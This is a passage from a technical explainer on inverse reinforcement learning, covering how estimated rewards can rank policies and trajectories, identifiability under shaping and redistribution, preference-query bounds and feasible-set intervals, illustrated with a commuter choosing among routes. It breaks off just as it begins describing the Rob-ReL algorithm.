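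Because the distance includes errors at later steps, it is stricter than a comparison from home requires. Suppose an estimate gives R's clear days a return of −20 and its jammed days −40. The average from home is still −30, but once the commuter is on the road, the estimate is off by 10 on both clear and jammed days, so the distance is 10. That error matters only for choices made after setting out.

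The stronger distance d^all is the maximum of d^π over all policies. Between the rewards in the first two rows of the table, the returns differ by 3 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, so d^all is 3. In the first version of their paper, Lazzati and Metelli compare policies using a loss that is almost the same as d^all. Their loss is the largest error in expected return over all policies, and it is never larger than d^all.

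Both measures guarantee accurate comparisons when the distance is small, but a large distance does not prove that the ranking is wrong. For example, an estimate that adds 10 to the return of every policy is at least 10 away from the truth, yet it does not change any ranking.

Earlier measures are harder to use for ranking. Metelli and colleagues (2023) calculate how much the policies that are optimal for the estimated reward lose under the true one, from the starting state where that loss is largest. With a simulator that can start in any state, an analyst can keep this loss small everywhere. Recorded trips may never reach some states, which is why Zhao and colleagues average over the states a policy visits. A bigger drawback for ranking is that the measure, like inverse learning error, considers only optimal policies, so it can be zero even when B and C are in the wrong order.

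The measure in Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2023) also uses optimal policies, but it compares two whole inference problems, the true one and the estimated one. Zhao and colleagues prove that this measure is zero whenever both problems contain the same expert policy, however badly the analyst has estimated the transitions. In their example, every action leads to state 1 in one environment and to state 2 in the other. The older measure gives zero, while Zhao and colleagues' measure gives at least 1. The analyst who saw three clear days in ten would also get a perfect score of zero on the older measure, because they know that the commuter takes A.

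The usual way to compare sets of rewards is the Hausdorff distance, which is small if every reward in each set has a close neighbour in the other. Zhao and colleagues instead pair rewards built from the same V and the same penalties, and take the largest distance between paired rewards. The result is never smaller than the Hausdorff distance under the same base measure, and can be larger.

### The ranking margin

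How far apart do two scores have to be before their order can be trusted? Suppose that the analyst scores π1 and π2 with r̂, and that each score is within ε of the policy's expected return under r. If π1 leads, the worst case is that its score is ε too high and the score of π2 is ε too low:

J(π1; r) − J(π2; r) ≥ J(π1; r̂) − J(π2; r̂) − 2ε

An estimated gap of more than 2ε therefore has the right sign. If the scores can be too low by up to ε but never too high, then π1's lead can't come from an inflated score. Only the error in π2 can reverse the order:

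J(π1; r) − J(π2; r) ≥ J(π1; r̂) − J(π2; r̂) − ε

In that case, a gap larger than ε is enough. Both rules follow from the definitions, but Zhao and colleagues do not state them as a theorem.

For example, under the reward that counts one euro as two minutes, the true returns are −29 for C and −30 for B. Let ε be 1.

| Route | Estimate | True return if errors go both ways | True return if estimates are never too high |
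|---|---|---|---|
| C | −29.2 | −30.2 to −28.2 | −29.2 to −28.2 |
| B | −30.9 | −31.9 to −29.9 | −30.9 to −29.9 |

C leads B by 1.7. If the estimates can be either too high or too low, this lead isn't enough to rank C first, because C's true value might be −30.2 and B's −29.9. If the estimates are never too high, C is ahead by at least 0.7.

An analyst who wants to be sure of a verdict before collecting the data needs more accuracy than this, because errors can also shrink the estimated gap. The true gap must exceed 4ε when errors go both ways and 2ε when they go one way. B and C are one minute apart, so the analyst would need to know each return to within 15 seconds in the first case and 30 in the second.

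These margins allow for the worst case in both errors at once. When two routes share a stretch, the errors on it cancel, so routes that differ by one side street may need a much smaller margin than the one calculated from ε for the whole journey.

### Estimating the rewards from recorded trips

Zhao and colleagues' offline algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism, works from a fixed set of recorded trips. A neighbour could drive instead of the commuter whose reward the analyst wants to know, as long as the commuter comments on each situation. The commuter can either name an action they would take or say whether they might take the neighbour's action. If the commuter drives, the trips already contain this information.

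The algorithm counts how often each action led to each next state and notes which actions the commuter would take. It puts these estimates into the recipe in place of the true values and then subtracts a deduction for uncertainty:

r̂_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Ê[V_{h+1}(s′)] − penalty_h(s, a) − deduction_h(s, a)

Ê is the average over the recorded next states. The algorithm does this for every V and every set of penalties under consideration, so its output is an estimated version of the whole recipe. Leaving out some small terms, the deduction is a constant times

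√(L × Var(V_{h+1}) / n) + H × L / n

where n is the number of times the data contain the action in that state at that step, Var(V_{h+1}) is the estimated variance of the next state's value, H is the number of steps, and L is a logarithmic factor. The deduction is large for rarely seen actions and for actions with unpredictable results. A cap proportional to H applies to actions that the data barely contain or don't contain at all.

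The constant is large enough that, with high probability, the deduction covers the errors in every state and action at once. When it does, the estimated reward never exceeds the true reward built from the same V and penalties. If we simplify the deduction to two standard errors and apply it to R, three clear trips out of ten give a standard error of 5.8 minutes for the average and a deduction of 11.6. The reward for turning onto R falls from 8 to −3.6, which is below its true value of 0, and R no longer ranks above A. With 480 clear trips out of 1,000, the reward before the deduction would be 0.8 and the deduction about 1.3.

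The guarantee is that, for a chosen policy, the distance d^π between each true reward and its estimate is at most ε once the number of trips reaches roughly

H⁴ × S × κ × log N / ε²

S is the number of states and κ measures how well the data cover the policy. Log N reflects how varied the functions V are. If any V is allowed, log N is about as large as S, so the number of trips grows with the square of the number of states. It can be far smaller if V has a simple structure, for instance if it is a weighted sum of a few features. Halving ε takes four times as many trips. (A second term grows only with 1/ε. When the commuter names actions, this term also depends on how rarely they choose their least common action, because the analyst has to see it at least once to know that it carries no penalty.)

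Zhao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. When any V is allowed, some problems require at least about

H² × S × κ × min(S, number of actions) / ε²

trips. To show this, they construct environments that differ only slightly in where one action leads. The policy to be scored always takes this action, while the data seldom contain it. An algorithm can tell the environments apart only by waiting for enough examples.

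Apart from H and logarithmic factors, the two bounds match if there are at least as many actions as states. Road networks have far more states than actions, with hundreds of thousands of segments and a few turns at each, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the lower bound can be raised. Both formulas also omit constants, so an analyst can't use them to calculate how many days to record. They are enough to answer the question in the paper's title, since the number of trips grows, apart from log N, much as it does in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the reward is known. The paper contains no experiments.

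### Data that cover both policies

The coverage coefficient κ compares what the policy does with what the data contain:

κ = (1 / HS) × Σ d_h(s, a; policy) / d_h(s, a; data)

The sum runs over all steps, states and actions, and d is the visitation distribution. Suppose the neighbour takes A on 70 per cent of days, B on 20 and C on 10. With one decision in one state, the coefficient for always taking A is 1/0.7, or about 1.4. It is 5 for B and 10 for C. Under the bound, scoring C as accurately as A takes seven times as many days. If the neighbour never takes C, the coefficient is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee for C.

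Ranking policies B and C requires accurate scores for both, so the data have to cover both, and good coverage of B can't make up for poor coverage of C. Strictly, the data need to cover only the parts where the policies differ. The same dataset can be used to score both policies, because the proof relies on a single condition that applies to all the recorded actions and doesn't depend on the policy.

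In the paper's easiest case, the data are the commuter's own trips and the policy is the commuter's own, so κ is 1 and the bound improves from H⁴ to H³. This case is the least useful here because, if the commuter drives A every day, the guarantee doesn't cover B or C, however long the record.

Zhao and colleagues, like Metelli and colleagues before them, count a reward as fitting only if it makes the person's policy optimal from every state, including states the person never reaches. Lazzati and colleagues object that this is too demanding for recorded data, because checking it takes data from the whole environment. They ask only that the policy be optimal from the start of the trip, but show that even then recorded data generally can't determine the set of fitting rewards. If an action never occurs in the data, even infinitely many more trips without it won't reveal where it leads.

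They therefore estimate two sets, one containing only rewards that certainly fit and a larger one containing every reward that might fit. The larger set is safer for ranking, because if every reward in it puts C ahead of B, so does the target reward.

An analyst who can collect new data can avoid the coverage problem. Zhao and colleagues' second algorithm, Reward Learning with Exploration, first learns to reach all parts of the environment, then asks for the commuter's comments as it travels. It bounds d^all, so one dataset supports a comparison of any two policies. In the sample bound, the number of actions replaces κ. However, the theorem applies only when ε is at most H^−9 × (S × number of actions)^−6. With ten steps, ten states and three actions, that is about 10^−18, so the result describes how the error eventually shrinks but doesn't predict what a realistic survey would achieve.

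### Why planning needs estimates that are never too high

Zhao and colleagues subtract the deduction because they want to use the reward for planning. Their Proposition 3.3 starts from a policy π whose expected return under r is within ε̄ of the best possible. It assumes that d^π(r, r̂) is at most ε and that r̂ never exceeds r for any step, state or action. A planner then uses r̂ to find a policy π̂ within ε′ of the best possible return under r̂. The proposition states that π̂ is within ε + ε′ + 2ε̄ of the best return under the true reward. The argument takes four steps:

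J(π̂; r) ≥ J(π̂; r̂), because r̂ never exceeds r

J(π̂; r̂) ≥ J(π; r̂) − ε′, because π̂ is nearly optimal for r̂

J(π; r̂) ≥ J(π; r) − ε, because the distance for π is small

J(π; r) ≥ best return − ε̄, because π is nearly optimal for r

Adding these up gives ε + ε′ + ε̄, slightly better than the published figure, which counts ε̄ twice.

Only the first step uses the condition that r̂ is never too high. Without it, the data would support the score of π but not that of π̂, which may use roads the data barely cover. Because a planner searches all policies for the highest score, it can choose one just because its score is an overestimate. This happened with R, where three clear days in ten gave a score of −22. The planner would have chosen R, which is four minutes worse than A on average under the same reward.

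Comparing two fixed policies involves no such search. If the data cover both, each score is within ε of the truth, and the 2ε margin allows for errors in either direction. Similarly, if the scores of ten routes on a fixed list are all within ε of their true values, the route with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best. Planning needs the extra condition only because it considers policies that the data don't cover.

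The deduction can make a ranking misleading. Suppose exactly five of the ten trips on R were clear. The plain estimate would be correct and would score R and B equally at −30. Two standard errors are now 12.6, so the deduction lowers R's score to −42.6. B's time never varies, so under the simplified rule its score stays at −30. R appears much worse only because the neighbour rarely drives there.

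The correct margin prevents a false verdict. If the plain estimate is within 12.6 of the truth, the reduced estimate is too low by 0 to 25.3. Subtracting the deduction makes the error one-sided but doubles its possible size, which cancels the advantage of the smaller margin. For any fixed pair, the two methods give the same verdicts if the analyst applies the right margin to each. Someone who only wants to compare policies can leave the deduction out of the score and use it as an error bar.

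### Estimation error and identification error

All these guarantees concern estimation error, the difference between a reward that fits the person's behaviour and the analyst's estimate of it. With enough data covering the relevant policies, this error shrinks towards zero for every V and every set of penalties. The analyst still doesn't know which V and penalties belong to the target reward, and choosing the wrong ones causes identification error.

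The rewards in the first two rows of the table order B and C differently, but with unlimited data the algorithm reproduces both perfectly. Both orders also satisfy the ranking margin, because it compares each estimate only with its own true counterpart. V adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the order depends only on the penalties. The daily drives along A show only that the penalties aren't negative.

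Lazzati and Metelli put bounds on the error that remains with infinite data. They assume that the target reward is in the feasible set, the set of all rewards that fit the data. The error of any chosen reward lies between its smallest and largest distance from the members of that set, and the data can't narrow this range further. If the first two rows were the only candidates, an analyst who chose the first would have an error of either 0 or 3 minutes, even after 10,000 more drives along A.

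Reducing this error takes a different kind of data. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which demonstrations from at least two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities reveal enough about the reward to use it for planning elsewhere. Because such demonstrations are hard to collect, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) first cycles through the available environments to get a reliable estimate, then selects those that will most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In the commuter example, closing route A for a day would create a new environment. If the commuter still acts optimally and takes C, the penalty for C is no larger than the penalty for B.

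## When two different rewards produce the same ranking

Two rewards can differ almost everywhere and still rank everything the same way. In Zhao and colleagues' recipe, for example, changing V never affects the order of the policies, but changing a penalty can. To judge how much identification error matters, an analyst has to know which differences between rewards don't change the ranking, and that depends on what they want to compare.

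### Four kinds of agreement

Two rewards for the same environment can agree in four ways:

- They have the same optimal policies, so a planner could use either.
- They put all policies in the same order of expected return.
- They put all trajectories in the same order of return.
- They have the same gap in return between any two trajectories.

Rewards with the same gaps also agree in the other three ways, because a policy's expected return is an average of trajectory returns. Rewards that put all policies in the same order must have the same optimal policies. No other implications hold among the four kinds of agreement. In particular, neither the order of the policies nor the order of the trajectories determines the other.

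Two rewards that share an optimum can still rank the other options differently. The commuter's two sets of weights both rank route A first but disagree on the order of B and C. With ten routes, rewards that agree on the best one could still put the other nine in 362,880 different orders.

### Changes that keep every policy in its place

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show which comparisons are preserved by different changes to a reward. Their reward can depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. Three of the changes they study preserve the order of all policies.

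Positive scaling multiplies the whole reward by a constant above zero. This multiplies every gap by the same constant, as converting minutes to seconds does, but does not change any ranking.

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, uses a function Φ that assigns a number to each state:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person gains γΦ(s′) on entering a state and pays Φ(s) on leaving one. To see what this does to a return, take a trajectory through the states s0, s1, and so on up to sn. The reward for the first step gains γΦ(s1). The second step loses Φ(s1), but discounting multiplies that loss by γ, so the two cancel. The same happens at every state in the middle, which leaves only the two ends:

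G′(ω) = G(ω) + γⁿΦ(sn) − Φ(s0)

If the trajectory goes on forever, γⁿΦ(sn) shrinks to zero. If it stops at a terminal state, such as work, Φ is zero there by definition. Either way, the return of a complete trajectory changes only by −Φ(s0), and the expected return of every policy changes by the average of −Φ over the starting states. All policies start from the same states, so the differences between their expected returns stay the same.

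Unfinished trajectories are different. Suppose that route A crosses a bridge, routes B and C share a road to a junction, and the commuter values a euro at two minutes. Suppose also that there is no discounting, and let Φ be 5 at the bridge and 0 everywhere else.

| Stretch | Original return | Return after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Home to bridge | −14 | −9 |
| Bridge to work | −12 | −17 |
| Home to junction | −12 | −12 |
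| Junction to work on B | −18 | −18 |
| Junction to work on C | −17 | −17 |
| All of A | −26 | −26 |
| All of B | −30 | −30 |
| All of C | −29 | −29 |

The complete routes have the same returns after shaping. But the drive to the junction, which scores 2 more than the drive to the bridge under the original reward, scores 3 less after shaping. Two fragments keep their order under shaping if they start in the same place and end in the same place, like the two ways of getting from the junction to work. (With discounting they must also have the same number of steps, unless they end at a terminal state.) Complete trajectories that start in different places can also change order, unless Φ is the same at every starting point. An analyst who knows the reward only up to shaping therefore can't tell whether the commuter would rather set out from home or from the gym.

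Adding a constant to every reward is a form of shaping only when trajectories never end. When they do end, it can change the ranking. If A has ten road segments and C has six, subtracting 1 per segment lowers A from −26 to −36 and C from −29 to −35, which puts C ahead. Arora and Doshi rely on the rule that adding a constant doesn't change the optimal policy, but this rule holds only when trajectories all have the same length or never end.

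The third change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) r′(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) r(s, a, s′)

Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution for changing how reward depends on the next state while keeping the average reward for each state and action the same. Expected return depends only on these averages, so every policy keeps the same value. Impossible transitions have no weight in the average, so their rewards can take any value.

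Any combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution preserves the ranking of policies. If every state is reachable, no other change preserves it. For use in testing, some researchers have therefore built measures that ignore these three changes when calculating the distance between two rewards.

### A coin and a lottery

Redistribution can change the ranking of trajectories without changing the ranking of policies. Suppose a person can either bet on a fair coin or not bet, and consider two rewards.

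| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet, heads | +1 | 0 |
| Bet, tails | −1 | 0 |
| Stay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected return of "bet" | 0 | 0 |
| Expected return of "stay" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who bets with probability p has an expected return of 0.5 × (1 − p) under both rewards, so every policy has the same value and every gap between policies is the same. The trajectories are in different orders, though. Under reward 1, winning the bet is the best outcome and losing it the worst. Under reward 2, staying out beats both. This makes no difference to someone deciding whether to bet, but it does to someone who looks back on two particular days and asks which went better. (A loaded coin would separate the policies too, which becomes important when the environment changes.)

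Two rewards can also rank individual trajectories the same way but rank lotteries over them differently. Suppose trajectories X, Y and Z have returns of 0, 6 and 10 under one reward, and a second reward raises Z to 20. The order stays the same. But an even lottery between X and Z has an expected return of 5 under the first reward, which is less than Y's 6, and 10 under the second, which is more.

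Such lotteries can arise even in a predictable environment. The commuter who tosses a coin to choose a route creates one on predictable roads, so even there the order of the trajectories doesn't determine the order of all policies. It does determine the optimal policy, because the commuter can take the best route every day. But if the only way to get Z is to risk X, the optimal policy also changes, and the person should choose Y under the first reward and gamble under the second.

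An analyst can find the missing information by asking a person to choose between Y and a lottery that gives either Z or X, and varying the odds. The person is indifferent when the probability of Z is 0.6 under the first reward and 0.3 under the second. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility is based on this kind of choice. Their theorem shows that a consistent person's preferences between lotteries determine the utilities up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.

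### What each kind of data can fix

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function that takes a reward and returns what the analyst would observe. If two rewards produce the same observations, no amount of data from that source can distinguish them. The source is good enough for a comparison if all the rewards it can't distinguish give the same result for that comparison. This is the best case, since it assumes unlimited data and a correct behavioural model.

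The table restates their theorems in terms of the four kinds of agreement, for trajectories with a single starting point. "Certain" means taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state.

| Data | Optimal policies | Order of policies | Order of trajectories | Gaps between trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Yes | No | No | No |
| Noisily rational demonstrations | Yes | Yes | If transitions are certain | If transitions are certain |
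| Noisy preferences between trajectories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noiseless preferences between trajectories | If transitions are certain | Not in general | Yes | Not in general |
| Preferences between lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to scale |

For optimal demonstrations, the rewards that remain are essentially those that Zhao and colleagues' recipe produces, except that any action that never occurs must carry a penalty above zero, because Skalse and colleagues assume that the demonstrator takes each optimal action at least some of the time. This rules out the reward that is zero everywhere. They admit that the assumption is demanding but argue that a mistake does little harm in planning, because the inferred reward still won't make a bad action optimal. The same mistake can do more harm to a ranking. If A and C are equally good and the commuter drives only A, out of habit, the analyst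 will wrongly place C below A.

Noisily rational demonstrators choose each action with probability proportional to e^(−β × penalty), where β measures how consistent they are. An analyst can therefore infer the size of each penalty from how often they take each action, just as route frequencies gave the gaps in return under maximum entropy. Optimal demonstrations show only that the penalties exist. Skalse and colleagues prove that the noisy choices determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution, and that the same holds for the maximum causal entropy model. Both results assume that β is known. Otherwise, the reward's scale is also undetermined.

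So a person who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does, and this is also true of preferences. Someone who always chooses the better of two trajectories reveals only their order, but occasional choices of the worse one can also reveal the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. For example, a commuter who picks a route at random one day in ten, and otherwise takes A, will drive B and C equally often no matter how much worse one of them is, so the analyst can't learn the order of B and C from those mistakes.

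Preferences between fragments can be stronger still. If the noise follows the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, the analyst can offer a choice between making a single move and making none. The fragment without a move has a return of zero, so the reward for the move is

r = (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that the person prefers to move. With β = 1, someone who prefers the move 27 per cent of the time assigns it a reward of −1. Repeating this for every possible move recovers the whole reward, without even the freedom to shape it. This relies on people being able to answer some odd questions, such as whether they would rather drive down one street or not drive at all.

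Without noise, what we can learn about the reward from comparing fragments depends on the environment. In one of the paper's examples, a person stays in a single state and has two actions. With γ = 0.9, suppose the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 1.9. Taking the first action twice gives 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, the same as taking the second once. Every reward function that ranks the fragments the same way must preserve this tie, so the ratio between the two rewards is fixed and only their scale can vary. In another example, the first move gives a positive reward and every later move gives zero. Changing the first reward to any other positive number leaves the ranking the same.

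Skalse and colleagues don't fully describe which rewards remain possible given noiseless preferences between complete trajectories. If the person can compare all infinitely long trajectories, including ones that are impossible in the environment, their ranking determines the reward up to scaling and shaping, provided γ is at least 0.5. This result doesn't apply to the lottery example because it has only three trajectories.

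Skalse and colleagues show that combining two sources leaves fewer possible rewards than either does alone, provided neither contains all the information in the other. In the coin example, noisily rational choices reveal that betting is worth 0.5 less than staying, and noiseless preferences reveal that heads is better than staying and staying is better than tails. If staying is worth 0.5, the reward must be x for heads and −x for tails, with x above 0.5. This excludes reward 2, but x is still unknown.

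### Does a simpler reward avoid the problem?

Many papers on IRL use rewards that do not depend on the next state. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell first described the ambiguity for optimal behaviour with rewards that depend only on the state. In 2021, Cao and colleagues described it for the causal entropy model, with rewards that depend on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate argue that including the next state reveals structure that these analyses miss.

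If the reward can't depend on the next state, redistribution on its own is impossible. Skalse and colleagues say that noisily rational demonstrations would then leave the same ambiguity as noisy preferences between trajectories. This is true when transitions are certain, but road R is a counterexample when they aren't. Suppose one reward gives a return of −10 for a clear day on R and −50 for a jammed one, while another gives −28 and −32. Both rewards depend only on the state and action. Both average −30, and the commuter has no choices left once on R, so noisily rational commuters with these two rewards behave identically. But route A has a return of −26 under both rewards, so a clear day on R is better than A under the first and worse under the second.

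The two rewards differ by both shaping and redistribution. Shaping moves some of the reward from R to the turn onto R, where it depends on whether the day is clear. Redistribution then averages that part out. So even with the simpler kind of reward, an analyst should not expect demonstrations to determine how individual days compare when chance is involved.

### How many questions fix every trajectory comparison

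Unlimited preference data determine the order of all trajectories, but a person has to make each comparison. In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) study how few comparisons could be enough to find a reward that reproduces the person's preference between every pair of trajectories, rather than just a reward that leads to a good policy.

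In Drago and colleagues' setting, every trajectory has H steps, and any sequence of H state-action pairs counts as a trajectory. With ten states, three actions and ten steps, there are 30 possible pairs at each step and 30¹⁰ (about 590 trillion) trajectories. If a trajectory could have any value, each one would have to appear in at least one question. They therefore assume that a trajectory's value is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Comparing two trajectories that differ at only one step then shows which of the two state-action pairs has the higher reward at that step.

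For a person who always chooses the better trajectory, they prove two lower bounds, with S for the number of states and A for the number of actions:

offline: H × SA × (SA − 1) / 2

online: a constant times H × SA × log₂(SA)

Offline, the analyst writes all the questions in advance. In the worst case they have to compare every pair with every other pair at each step, because any two might be neighbours in the true order, and then only a direct comparison would show which is better. This takes 4,350 questions in the example. Online, the analyst can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. Once the commuter has preferred A to C and C to B, the analyst doesn't need to ask about A and B. Each step is then the same as sorting a list, and the formula gives about 1,470 questions, not counting the unknown constant.

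These are minimums, and meeting them doesn't guarantee a complete ranking. Suppose the commuter drives twice a day. The analyst asks the two questions the offline formula gives and learns that the commuter prefers A to B both in the morning and in the evening. The analyst still doesn't know whether A in the morning and B in the evening is better than the reverse, because that depends on the time of day at which the reward gap between A and B is larger.

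Drago and colleagues also show that, for some rewards, leaving out a needed question makes the distance between the set of rewards that fit the remaining answers and the set that fit all the preferences as large as the range of rewards allows. In the proof, the missing question concerns two trajectories that are next to each other in the true order. One reward gives nearly everything to the first and almost nothing to the second, and another does the opposite, yet both fit all the other answers.

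This is a worst case for the numbers in the reward, but the harm to a ranking can be large or small. For example, an analyst can sort ten routes with nine questions, each comparing two neighbours. Without the question comparing the fifth and sixth routes, there are two sorted groups of five with no link between them, so 25 of the 45 comparisons are unresolved. If the analyst had asked about all 45 pairs and lost one answer, at most one comparison would be unresolved.

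The analyst needs fewer different questions when answers are noisy. If the analyst knew the exact probability of each answer under the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, every question would give a gap, and adding gaps along a chain of questions would give all the others. This takes H × (SA − 1) questions, or 290 in the example.

In practice the analyst has to estimate each probability by asking the same question many times. Drago and colleagues find that questions work best when the person is almost indifferent. An error of one percentage point changes the estimated gap by 0.04 when the true probability is 50 per cent, and by about 1 when it is 99 per cent. By a standard approximation, measuring a gap equally well takes about 25 times as many answers at 99 per cent as at 50 per cent. Drago and colleagues regard the advantage of near-indifferent choices as a possible limitation of the formula, since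 one would expect strong preferences to be more informative. Strong preferences are more informative for someone who only wants the order, because a few answers are enough to show which trajectory wins 99 per cent of the time.

Their algorithm looks for a chain of such close comparisons and repeats them until the estimates are accurate enough. They tested it on small random environments with five steps. With three states, three actions and rewards between 0 and 1, even the loosest accuracy setting led to policies with an average value of 3.572, compared with a best possible value of 3.576. The stated aim was to order the trajectories, but this test measured only the policies.

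The number of answers the method needs is a bigger obstacle. With rewards of up to 5 in the same small environments, the search for a nearly optimal chain took an average of 191,250 rounds under the strictest setting and 4,560 under the loosest, although the resulting chains were almost equally good. Each round repeats every question still under consideration, starting with 36 per step. The method also assumes that the analyst can construct any trajectory, so some questions might concern drives that no road network allows.

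## Comparisons that the evidence settles and comparisons it leaves open

Most uses of an inferred reward need only a few comparisons, and the evidence may settle those even if it leaves much of the ranking open. An analyst can check whether a comparison is settled by calculating the gap between the two options under every reward in the feasible set, the set of all rewards that fit the data.

### The smallest and largest gap

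For two policies π1 and π2, let m and M be the smallest and largest gaps that a feasible reward can produce:

m = the minimum of J(π1; r) − J(π2; r) over all feasible rewards r

M = the maximum of J(π1; r) − J(π2; r) over all feasible rewards r

If m is zero or more, no feasible reward puts π2 ahead, so π1 is certainly at least as good. If M is zero or less, π2 is certainly at least as good. Both cases settle the comparison, although some feasible rewards may produce a tie. If m is negative and M is positive, the comparison is open, because two rewards that fit the data equally well rank the policies in opposite orders. The same test works for trajectories, with returns in place of expected returns.

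Suppose route A, which the commuter drives every day, is the best choice for someone who dislikes driving time and tolls and cares about nothing else. We measure returns in minutes and write w for the number of minutes a euro is worth to the commuter. A is at least as good as B only if 20 + 3w is at most 30, which means w is at most 10/3. The comparison with C only requires w to be at most 5, so the feasible values of w run from 0 to 10/3. Each gap is a linear function of w, so its smallest and largest values are at the two ends of this range.

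| Comparison | Gap in minutes | Gap if w = 0 | Gap if w = 10/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 10 − 3w | 10 | 0 |
| A minus C | 5 − w | 5 | 1.67 |
| C minus B | 5 − 2w | 5 | −1.67 |
| Even mix of A and B, minus C | 0.5w | 0 | 1.67 |
| A nine days in ten, otherwise B, minus C | 4 − 0.7w | 4 | 1.67 |

Only the comparison between B and C is open. C could be five minutes better or 1.67 minutes (5/3) worse.

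Tossing a coin between A and B averages 25 minutes and 1.50 euros, so it takes as long as C and costs less. Anyone who dislikes tolls would prefer it to C, whatever the recorded drives show. The drives are needed for the comparison in the last row, where taking A nine days in ten averages 21 minutes and 2.70 euros, which is faster than C but more expensive. Someone who valued a euro at more than about 5.7 minutes would prefer C, but the drives rule out that valuation.

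The evidence can settle which of two policies is better without settling which of the drives they produce are better. For example, the coin policy sends the commuter down B on half of the days, and the evidence leaves open whether B is better than C.

### Counting departures from the person's policy

With two features, the analyst can find the ends of the interval by hand. The recipe from Zhao and colleagues gives a general rule for anyone who acts optimally, whatever form the reward takes. To get a policy's expected return, the analyst adds up the average reward at each step. The V terms cancel from one step to the next, as they do in potential shaping, which leaves only the starting value and the penalties for actions the person never takes:

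J(π; r) = V_1(s_1) − Σ d_h(s, a; π) × penalty_h(s, a)

Call an action a departure if the person never takes it in that state at that step. A policy's expected return is then a constant minus the penalties for its departures, each multiplied by the probability that the policy makes it. The constant is the same for every policy, so it drops out of the gap:

J(π1; r) − J(π2; r) = Σ [d_h(s, a; π2) − d_h(s, a; π1)] × penalty_h(s, a)

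If π1 makes no departure more often than π2 does, every term is zero or positive, so π1 is certainly at least as good as π2. If π1 makes some departure more often, it is not certainly at least as good, because one of the feasible rewards penalizes only that departure, and π2 is better under that reward.

This condition is hard to meet. Suppose ten routes separate at the commuter's home and the commuter always takes the same one. Each of the other nine departs from that route in a different way, so the rule settles the nine comparisons that include the commuter's route and leaves open the 36 among the other routes. The rule also settles some comparisons between mixtures of routes. If A is the commuter's route and B is another, taking B one day in ten and A otherwise is at least as good as taking each half the time.

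The rule requires the analyst to know what the person would do everywhere, including places the person never goes. This can be an advantage. Suppose B and C share a road from home to a junction, and the commuter says they would continue along C if they were ever at that junction. Taking C then involves one departure, leaving home on the shared road, while taking B involves that departure and a second one at the junction. C must therefore be at least as good as B, which the analyst could not have learned from watching the commuter drive along A for years.

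### How the form of the reward settles comparisons

By this rule, the even mix of A and B is no longer comparable with C. The mix involves taking B half the time, which someone who always takes C never does, and always taking C is also a departure. If p is the penalty for B and q the penalty for C, the mix leads C by

q − 0.5p

which is negative if, for example, p is 4 and q is 1. The mix then loses 2 on average and C loses only 1.

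The commuter behaves as before, but the reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of minutes and euros. Under the two-feature assumption, the penalties are p = 10 − 3w and q = 5 − w, so they can't vary separately, and q − 0.5p is always 0.5w. The assumption, rather than the data, settled the comparison. That assumption would be wrong if route B passed something the commuter strongly dislikes, such as a dangerous crossing. The coin policy would then be worse than calculated, and the drives along A would not show this.

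Adding a feature to the reward can only enlarge the feasible set, so it can't settle an open comparison, and it may reopen one that was settled with fewer features. An analyst who reports a settled comparison should therefore say which features the result depends on. One way to check the result is to recalculate the interval with a more flexible reward and see whether the order changes.

### Reporting the middle of the interval

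Even when the evidence doesn't settle which of two trajectories or policies is better, someone may want to estimate the difference in their returns. Lazzati and Metelli developed a way to choose an estimate and bound its error. They treat each piece of evidence as a constraint on the target reward. A demonstration might require the return of the demonstrator's policy to be within a tolerance t of the best possible return, and a preference might require one trajectory to score at least as high as another. They also introduce comparisons between whole policies, where a person says which of two other agents behaves better. The feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy all the constraints.

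They note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and treat it as the true one. They object that there is no reason to expect the chosen reward to work well, and that the user gets no estimate of the possible error. Instead, they propose choosing the output with the smallest worst-case loss over the whole feasible set. Unlike a Bayesian method, this doesn't require probabilities for the candidate rewards.

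If the output is an estimate x of the gap between two policies, the worst case is at one end of the interval. The error can be as large as M − x or x − m, whichever is greater. Moving x towards one end reduces one of these and increases the other, so the best choice makes them equal:

estimate = (M + m) / 2

worst error = (M − m) / 2

C is better than B by an estimated 1.67 minutes, but that estimate could be wrong by up to 3.33 minutes, so the evidence leaves their order open. The order is settled when the estimate is at least as far from zero as the worst error. An analyst who had picked the feasible reward with w = 0 would report a gap of 5 minutes and could be wrong by up to 6.67.

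The worst error also measures how much uncertainty the evidence leaves about a particular question, and Lazzati and Metelli call it the uninformativeness of the feedback. The same drives leave a worst error of 3.33 minutes when comparing C and B, 1.67 for A and C, and 0.83 for the even mix and C. The worst error is zero for planning with A open, because taking A is optimal whatever w is. When the task is to output a complete reward instead of a single gap, the reward with the smallest worst-case loss can lie outside the feasible set.

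### Finding the interval from data

Robustness for Reward Learning, or Rob-ReL, is Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm for estimating the gap between two policies from demonstrations, trajectory comparisons and policy comparisons. It works as follows:

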